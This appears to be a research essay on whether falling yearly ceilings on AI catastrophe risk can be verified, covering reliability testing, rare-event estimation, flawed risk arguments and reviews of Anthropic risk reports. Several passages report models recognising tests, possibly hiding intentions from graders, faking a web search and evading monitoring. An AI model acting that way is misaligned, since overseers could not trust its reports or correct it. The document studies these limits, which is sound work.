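A Bayesian analyst combines the record with what they believed beforehand. One choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of the yearly risk p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a common approach in safety work. After t clean years, the mean estimate of p is 1/(t + 2) and the 95% credible bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(t + 1)). Ten clean years give a mean of 8.3% and a bound of 24%, which is only slightly lower than the bound calculated without a prior.

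The uniform prior also starts from an average risk of 50% a year, which few people would accept for an AI catastrophe. A more reasonable prior gives much lower figures, but they then come almost entirely from the prior. The analyst from earlier has ten equally credible models, nine of which put the risk at one in a million a year and one at one in 1,000. Ten clean years reduce the probability of the alarming model from 10% to 9.9%. It would take about 750 clean years to bring it below 5%, at which point the 95% upper bound would drop to one in a million. A colleague who initially gave the alarming model a 4% chance would have had that bound before any clean years.

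Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found the same thing in their study of computers that control aircraft and reactors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) considers an engineer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one example, the engineer must already believe before the test that the chance is 46%, so the test adds four percentage points. An observer with no prior belief could expect only an even chance that the program would run for as long again as it already had, which here means another 1,000 hours.

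Some statisticians try to limit the influence of the prior by having the assessor specify only part of it, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with this belief would give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

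A prior belief that the system has no dangerous faults is especially useful here, because testing can strengthen it and a system without such faults meets every ceiling, however low. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that over a very long future, conservative confidence in failure-free operation falls to the probability that the software is fault-free. A risk budget covers an endless future, so confidence in meeting it would depend on the same probability. Engineers can sometimes argue that a reactor's shutdown program is simple enough to be free of faults, but nobody has a comparable argument for a large language model.

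It also matters whether the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that the outcome of one test may influence or resemble the next. A very long run of successes can then reduce confidence in a reliability claim, because the tests start to look like repeats of each other. This can't happen if the assessor gives some probability to the software being perfect. Successive years of AI use are also far from independent, since the same companies, training methods and safeguards carry over.

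A record without extinction has a further problem, because nobody would be alive to observe a record with one. If there were equal numbers of safe and dangerous worlds, and each dangerous world had a 50% chance of dying out every century, only about one dangerous world in 1,024 would be left after ten centuries. Its inhabitants would have the same clean record as people in the safe worlds. People who reason as if they could have been born in any surviving world should conclude that theirs is almost certainly safe. People who take their own existence as given would expect a clean record either way, so they learn nothing from it.

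Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right, but under either one the effect can only weaken the record as evidence, so 3/t is the favorable reading. The problem is much smaller for the event in the LEAP and AIRO forecasts, the death of a tenth of humanity, because about nine people in ten would survive and could record it.

### Testing instead of waiting

Testers can run many trials in a year. The arithmetic is the same, with trials in place of years. According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), testers need 30,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. For 99% confidence, they need 46,000.

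Even this is far too slow for the most critical systems. The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that this still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Testers who began with no prior belief would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that it would last another billion.

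Also in 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

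Both papers examined ways around the problem, including fixing each fault that testing reveals and using the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures get fixed first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this kind to six experimental programs and found that for one of them, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

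Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million uses, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers can check the individual failure rates, and multiplying them gives an extremely small one. However, when researchers had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because the programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can show that failures are not independent, but can't show that they are independent enough, because that would require waiting for joint failures that should almost never happen. An AI developer who layers several AI monitors has the same problem, particularly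 if the monitors learned from similar data.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written twenty years after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still considered its basic message valid, but said they would now put more weight on confidence in a claim and on evidence that a system might be perfect. Cheaper computers had also made it possible to simulate far more testing, so the doubt was now whether the simulated surroundings were realistic and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted.

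The lowest failure probability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence about it and the confidence required, and testers with more money can demonstrate a lower one. Other writers often wrongly credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit and that applying one to all systems "would be absurd".

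Butler and Finelli's calculation for slow systems shows how much testing time depends on how often a system receives inputs. A program that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. To verify a yearly ceiling of c at 95% confidence, testers need about 3/c years' worth of use without failure, measured at the rate the world uses the system.

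For the year-5 ceiling of one in 16,000, testers need 48,000 years' worth of harmless trials. If people send AI systems a billion queries a day and any of them could start a catastrophe, that is about 17.5 quadrillion trials. If a catastrophe could come only through 1,000 especially dangerous decisions a year, 48 million trials would be enough. Keeping AI systems away from most dangerous decisions would therefore make the remaining risk smaller and easier to verify, provided the list of dangerous decisions was complete.

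### Whether AI tests meet the conditions

Ladkin explains that these counts hold only if the test inputs have the same distribution as future inputs, the testers notice every failure, and the chance of failure stays constant. Even small departures from these conditions can matter. In one of Ladkin's examples, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

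OpenAI has made the most thorough attempt to meet these conditions for a language model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in real use.

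Realistic inputs make tests much harder for a model to recognize, which matters because a model that can recognize a test may behave better during it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from ordinary use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every set of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, the share labeled as tests and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

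The predictions were usually good, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which the 2011 retrospective predicted would become the new source of doubt. An error of this size would be larger than the 16-fold reduction from halving a ceiling every year for four years.

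Old conversations also can't contain uses that people have not thought of yet. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence about sudden jumps in what models can do. This is a serious gap for a catastrophe ceiling, because a model that could cause a catastrophe would probably have abilities or access that earlier models lacked.

A reliable judge may be harder to find than realistic inputs. If the judge notices only half the failures, the upper bound doubles, as if the testers had run half as many trials. If it notices one in 100, the bound is 100 times higher. The OpenAI graders relied on the model's written reasoning to detect deceptive behavior, but Williams and colleagues say future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. A model that concealed its failures completely could pass any number of trials without lowering the bound.

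The system also changes. The study covers four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. Replies with extremist content became about 18 times as common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell by more than half with GPT-5.2, then rose almost sixfold with GPT-5.4. The rates were all low, at most 4.6 per 100,000, so chance may explain some of these changes. But a tester who relied on evidence from GPT-5 would have badly underestimated the rate for GPT-5.1. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next.

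From about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the study's researchers could rule out new kinds of misbehavior occurring in more than about one in 35,000 replies. The simple rule of dividing three by the number of trials would have given a limit of one in 233,000. The researchers' limit is more cautious because they assumed that the audit might overlook a behavior that appears fewer than ten times, and because it covers up to ten new behaviors at once. With a billion replies a day, a behavior just below the researchers' limit could occur almost 29,000 times daily.

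### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear. This could make much smaller risks verifiable, because a model that gives a safe answer may have come close to giving a dangerous one, and testers can measure how close.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, measured the probability that a model would produce a specified harmful output in response to each query. Most queries had a tiny probability and a few had a much larger one. When ranked, the highest probabilities followed a regular curve, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten (on a suitable scale) and extended it to predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, the forecast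 was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the cases involving misuse.

Across all their tests on misuse, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time. A regulator who needs a 95% upper bound would have to add a generous margin to such a forecast. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, and they assumed that future queries would resemble the tested ones, but attackers have every reason to make theirs different. Even if a regulator accepted a thousandfold extrapolation, the year-5 ceiling would still require testing equivalent to 48 years of use, instead of 48,000.

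In importance sampling, testers make a dangerous output more common, count how often it appears, and then correct for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to answer harmful questions. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. An answer 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, for instance, counts as a thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple repetition needs.

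Their results also show that testing one answer per question can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one question is a poor guide to the probability for another.

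*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to the questions instead of the answers. The method estimates which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, samples more of those, and corrects for the oversampling. It can measure error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. This precision is impressive, but the ceiling in the illustrative schedule drops below this range in year 5.

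To estimate smaller probabilities, researchers split one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one response in ten is unusually bad, one in ten of those is worse still, and so on through nine stages, then one response in a billion reaches the last stage, but testers never have to find anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach on 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured how often the models produce extremely long replies and, for most of the models, how often a reply gets stuck repeating itself. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the results changed substantially when they used a different one, so they warn against reading the figures as rates in real use.

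In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested such methods at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where they had true values for comparison. They had those values only because they used tiny models with one to four layers and defined the event as the model producing a particular next word or word fragment. Some methods found no examples of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to estimate too high. An estimate of zero would satisfy every ceiling in a schedule, so a regulator who accepted these methods would have to know whether each one tends to estimate too high or too low.

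All these methods need an event that a judge can recognize in a model's output, and splitting also needs a scale of severity that leads up to it. A catastrophe happens in the world, usually after many outputs and many human decisions. The methods could reduce the uncertainty in one factor of a larger estimate, such as how often a model gives dangerous help, but not in the others. Researchers can check the methods only where the true probability is large enough to measure, or where the model is very small. Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that a method's accuracy for moderately rare failures is little reason to trust it for extremely rare ones.

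### Repairing faults as they appear

Aircraft are much safer than their tests can prove. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates that if each critical system on an airliner failed at the highest rate that tests alone can't rule out, the world would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was around 40, from all causes. It was lower partly because engineers repair faults once they show up and most failures don't bring down the aircraft.

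Bishop turns this into a bound on accidents. Suppose a program contains N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful repair with probability f, and a failure causes an accident with probability a. A fault then fails 1/f times on average before someone fixes it, so

expected accidents over the whole lifetime ≤ N × a / f.

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula because a fault that causes frequent failures gets fixed early, while one that causes few failures does little harm in the meantime. Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of repair after each failure, and one accident per 1,000 failures. If the airlines ground the entire fleet after each failure until the repair attempt is over, the expected totals over the fleet's life are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during three-month repairs, the expected number of accidents rises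 to 0.021. Averaged over five years of flying, this is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without any repairs.

This is the most hopeful argument for a declining schedule, because it limits the total number of accidents over all time, as a risk budget does. It also explains why the risk should fall from year to year. But it works only if people survive most failures and learn from them, and after extinction nobody would be left to make the first repair. If every failure were a catastrophe, *a* would be 1 and the same formula would allow ten catastrophes.

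Bishop's argument also assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so testers can fully trust the repaired program only after another long run without failure. AI developers also replace each model with a more capable one every few months. If each new model brought one new dangerous fault, Bishop's figures would allow 0.01 expected accidents per model, five times the illustrative schedule's budget for all time. Bishop also acknowledges that early users might face a higher risk than the average, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument.

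### The race between the ceiling and the evidence

If a ceiling halves every year, the evidence needed to verify it doubles every year. The table gives the years' worth of failure-free use needed for each ceiling in the illustrative schedule, calculated as 3/c.

| Year | Ceiling | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 years' worth |
| 5 | 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 years' worth |
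| 11 | 1 in 1,024,000 | 3.1 million years' worth |
| 21 | about 1 in a billion | 3.1 billion years' worth |

To double their total evidence every year, testers must collect as much new evidence each year as in all the earlier years combined. If the total grows by only half each year, testers who start with just enough evidence to support the ceiling will have about one-eighteenth of what they need after ten years. Under the inverse-square schedule, the required total grows more slowly. The total for year 11 is only 21% more than for year 10, though it amounts to 363,000 years' worth of use.

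Two things make a declining ceiling harder to verify for AI. If the ceiling on yearly risk halves every year while the use of AI doubles, the risk per use has to fall to a quarter, so proving it takes four times as many trials. And when a new model replaces an old one, much of the old evidence no longer applies. In the worst case, testers have to collect the full amount of evidence again for every model, in the few months before the next one arrives.

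Computing power could speed up testing too, and AI systems can run and grade tests themselves. But even if OpenAI doubled the 700,000 conversations in its study every year for 20 years, and its audit worked just as well at that scale, it could rule out only new misbehavior that occurs more than about once in 37 billion replies. At a billion replies a day, a behavior just below that limit could still occur about ten times a year.

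## Doubt about the risk analysis itself

An analyst who can't run enough trials to measure a risk can still calculate it from theory, and the result can be arbitrarily small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. No record of safe operation could support such a figure, so it depends entirely on the physics behind it. If there is even a one in a billion chance that the physics is wrong, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that possibility.

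### The risk if the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is unsound times the chance that it is unsound. A safety report normally gives only the risk if its argument is sound.

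Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. For that reader, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the one in a million risk from a possible flaw would remain.

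Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate of a middling risk as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and plenty of room to rise. The correction also matters much less for large risks. Adding one in 100,000 turns 10% into 10.001%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%.

Another objection is that the argument would make even trivial acts seem dangerous, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that their own paper could be wrong, but someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would still have to raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

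The hardest number to supply is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues show how much depends on this number in the case of the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument showing that it was.

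For AI, people who stop trusting a safety argument can fall back on what they believed before they read it, which might be one of the forecasts described earlier. The next table shows the largest chance of a flaw in the argument that would keep the total risk within the ceiling, assuming that the risk is zero if the argument is sound and equals the forecast if it isn't. The comparison is again rough because the forecasts cover different catastrophes.

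| Year and ceiling | Skeptical group (1 in 65,000) | LEAP experts to 2050 (1 in 1,200) | Hubinger (1 in 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 1 in 16,000 | any | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 8: 1 in 128,000 | 51% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 11: 1 in 1,024,000 | 6% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 21: about 1 in a billion | 0.006% | 0.0001% | 0.000009% |

In year 11, a skeptic could accept a safety argument with a 6% chance of being wrong, but someone who shares Hubinger's view would need that chance to be below one in 10,000. A regulator therefore can't use a safety argument to avoid the dispute among forecasters, because the forecasts determine how reliable the argument has to be.

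### How often scientific arguments fail

Nobody keeps statistics on failed risk analyses, so Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of scientific papers instead. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

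People make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the result. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in around 88% of them.

These figures are crude stand-ins for the chance that a risk analysis is badly wrong. Most spreadsheet errors don't reverse a conclusion, and a team assessing the risk of a global catastrophe would presumably check its work more carefully than most. Still, if a good AI safety argument had a 0.1% to 1% chance of a serious flaw, then under the LEAP column even a perfect result from it would stop being enough to verify the ceiling between year 8 and year 12.

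Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used heat conduction to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory and knew the work was dangerous, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

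AI risk analysts have much less theory to rely on. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even for the coming months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become able to overpower a state.

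The length of an argument also matters, because each step could contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. One team put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the survival of stars exposed to similar natural collisions. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the team's argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

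The RHIC safety case was flawed because it overlooked the fact that nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth, the same problem that weakens humanity's clean record. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected for it. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out not to matter, but nobody knew that during those five years.

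Independent arguments can reduce this kind of doubt. The LHC safety study first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. It then argued that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. Finally, it argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three such arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. However, it is hard to show that the arguments are independent, as it is with several versions of a program. Ord and colleagues also recommend having separate teams repeat the calculations and having a "red team" argue that the danger is real.

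### What an assessor can be certain of

Safety engineers report to people who often want a single number. A common shortcut is to say, "I'm 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 100,000, so I can treat one in 1,000 as certain." *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, a 2011 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines when this is justified. The licensing of the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B reactor partly prompted the work.

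Suppose an assessor is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement gives a 1 − x chance that the failure probability is exactly y, and an x chance that the system is certain to fail. The overall probability of failure on the next use is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

An assessor who is 95% confident that the annual risk is below one in 100,000 can be sure only that the probability of failure is no higher than just over 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, so lowering the claimed risk further hardly helps. To guarantee a risk no higher than one in 1,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the risk was below one in 10,000. To guarantee a risk no higher than one in 10,000, the assessor would need to have less than one in 10,000 doubt, however low the claimed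 risk.

This is too harsh, because it assumes that catastrophe is certain within the year if the analysis is wrong. Hardly anyone believes that about AI. Bishop and colleagues themselves say the result is too conservative to be useful when based only on prior belief.

The result improves quickly as the system operates without failure, since a system certain to fail would have failed on its first use. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Before any testing, the guaranteed limit on the chance of failure per use is about 1%. After 50 uses without failure, it is 0.057%, only slightly above the original claim of 0.05%.

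The same formula gives slower progress when applied to yearly risks. Ten clean years would reduce the 5% figure to about 0.18%, but reducing it to one in 10,000 would take about 210 clean years. The first few clean years rule out near-certain disaster but provide very little evidence about a risk of 1% or less. Realistic trials could speed this up only if they met the conditions in the previous section.

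Successful operation, however long, cannot bring the guaranteed figure below y unless the assessor also assigns some probability to the system having no faults, and nobody can justify doing that for a large language model.

The assessor can also assume that catastrophe is less than certain if the analysis is wrong. If the risk in that case would be at most 1% a year, an assessor who is 95% confident in an estimate of one in 100,000 can support an overall figure of about one in 2,000. To get down to one in 10,000, the assessor would have to show that the risk would stay below about one in 550 even if the main analysis failed. This is much more reasonable than removing all doubt, but it would require a separate argument, which could also be wrong.

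### The same mistake every year

A declining schedule adds another difficulty, because a mistake in the analysis can persist while the ceilings fall. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is 1% a year. This possibility adds about 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, to the risk each year. That amount alone equals the ceiling in year 2, is eight times the ceiling in year 5, and is more than 500 times the ceiling in year 11.

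If the analysis is wrong and the risk is 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within twenty years is 18.2%. Multiplying that by the 5% chance that the analysis is wrong gives 0.9%, over four times the illustrative schedule's budget for all time, even if the risk is zero whenever the analysis is right. Staying within the budget over those twenty years would require the chance that the analysis is wrong to be below 1.1%, and that would leave nothing for any other risk.

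Repeating the analysis every year helps very little if the analysts use the same methods and assumptions each time. Twenty years without a catastrophe would also help little, lowering the probability that the analysis is wrong from 5% to 4.1%.

Somebody might find the mistake sooner, but if it took five years, as it did at RHIC, the expected damage would already be 0.245%, still more than the whole budget. A recent mistake in AI took less time to find. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap for eleven months, so its assessment during that time relied on a partly missing safeguard.

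An error that persists from year to year should not be counted as a new risk each year. Bishop and colleagues warn against taking a conservative figure for one use and compounding it over many. If a regulator compounded the 5% bound from the earlier example every year, the chance of catastrophe over twenty years would come out at 64%. Under the assessor's stated beliefs, it is at most about 5%, because there is a 95% chance that the analysis is right in all twenty years. This limits how much a mistake shared across the years can add to the risk, but the limit is still 25 times the illustrative budget.

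### A small bound can still be too large

Even a correct bound may not be low enough. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) examined the figures physicists had used to reassure the public about RHIC. The best-known bound put the chance of a strangelet destroying the Earth during the collider's planned ten years of operation at less than two in 100 million.

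With six billion people alive at the time, a risk at that level would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from a second team, one in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that team had said a bound of one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The team withdrew the phrase after Kent criticized it, but he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again based on the revised assessment.

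Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which called for further safety work until the annual risk was below one in a million. The accidents the policy covered would typically kill about five people. For an event that killed everyone, the annual risk would have to be below about one in a million billion (10^−15) to keep the expected deaths equally low. The published RHIC bound was two million times higher than that. When Kent also counted the lives of future generations, he got a limit of about 10^−22 per year.

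These figures don't mean the collider was dangerous. Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. The physicists had shown that the risk was below a certain level, but nobody had settled whether that level was low enough. Some of them also misread their own result, writing that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the highest annual risk their bound allowed, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

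One reply Kent considers is that experiments bring benefits, which could justify some risk, although they don't make it negligible. Another is that a limit of 10^−15 might stop many useful activities. Kent answers that researchers had hardly tried to bound the risk more tightly, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have improved the bounds for RHIC. This is plausible for the bounds themselves, but the chance of an error in the argument restricts how small a risk such work can establish. If a 30-step argument has a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw, the risk if it is flawed would have to be below one in three trillion to meet Kent's limit.

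Kent advised agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it. A schedule of declining ceilings would set the limits in advance. Finding reviewers who are independent and well enough informed has proved harder in AI.

### Agreeing with a rating without trusting the case for it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a current example of an AI company's argument about risk. The part on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, consists of eight main claims. Anthropic grades most of them in words. For example, it considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

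Words like these are hard to compare with a numerical ceiling. Suppose that "very unlikely" meant 1% and "somewhat likely" meant 60% (I invented these numbers; they are not Anthropic's). The chance of severe misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain would then be 0.4%, or one in 250. To stay below the year-5 ceiling, Anthropic would also have to show that such a failure would lead to a catastrophe less than once in 64 cases. If "very unlikely" meant 0.1% instead, Anthropic would only have to show that it would do so less than once in six cases. Both readings of "very unlikely" are reasonable, but they require very different evidence.

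The nonprofit evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In the terms used by Ord and colleagues, they accepted the conclusion but saw a substantial probability that the argument was unsound.

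They could do both because they had another reason to think the risk was low, which was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability will become a weaker reason as models improve, just when a declining schedule would require a stronger one. A regulator who recorded only that METR agreed with the rating would miss that the agreement depended mainly on the models' limited capability.

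Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from testing. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think its monitoring was worse than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly limited because they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

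METR's other reviews also found weaknesses in the support for risk ratings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. Part of METR's confidence came from weeks of use without a major incident, which is good evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against a one in 16,000 annual risk. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

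A regulator could ask companies to estimate the chance that they have missed something. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer suggest that a company estimate the chances that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect one, or fails to provide adequate protection, and then estimate the risk that remains after all its safeguards. None of the five company frameworks they examined, which dated from 2023 to early 2025, included a process for producing such estimates.

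Collman and colleagues expect honest figures to show that continued development is reckless, and they believe disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI. But their proposal doesn't depend on that belief. Someone who considers the risk tiny should also be able to say how likely the analysis is to be wrong. Collman and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates would be guesses, but other people could see and criticize them.

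Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that companies' safety claims are precise enough to verify yet and would rather have outside investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge how likely an analysis is to be wrong, instead of relying on the company's or the reviewer's estimate.

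## Judging compliance by a central estimate or by an upper bound

A company's risk analysis gives a range of possible risks, some more likely than others. Even a regulator who accepts the analysis, including its stated uncertainty, must decide which point in that range has to be below the ceiling. For the analyst with ten models, this choice determined whether the year-5 ceiling was met, because the median was far below it while the mean and the upper bound were above it.

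### Three rules and a worked example

A law could require that the median, the mean, or the 95% upper bound of a company's risk estimate lie below the annual ceiling. Suppose the ceiling on the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is one in 10,000 for the year, and a company's median estimate is two in 100,000. Suppose also that the company's uncertainty is lognormal (the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve), with an error factor of 10. The company then gives a 5% chance that the risk is more than ten times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than a tenth of the median.

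For a lognormal uncertainty,

95% upper bound = median × error factor

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645.

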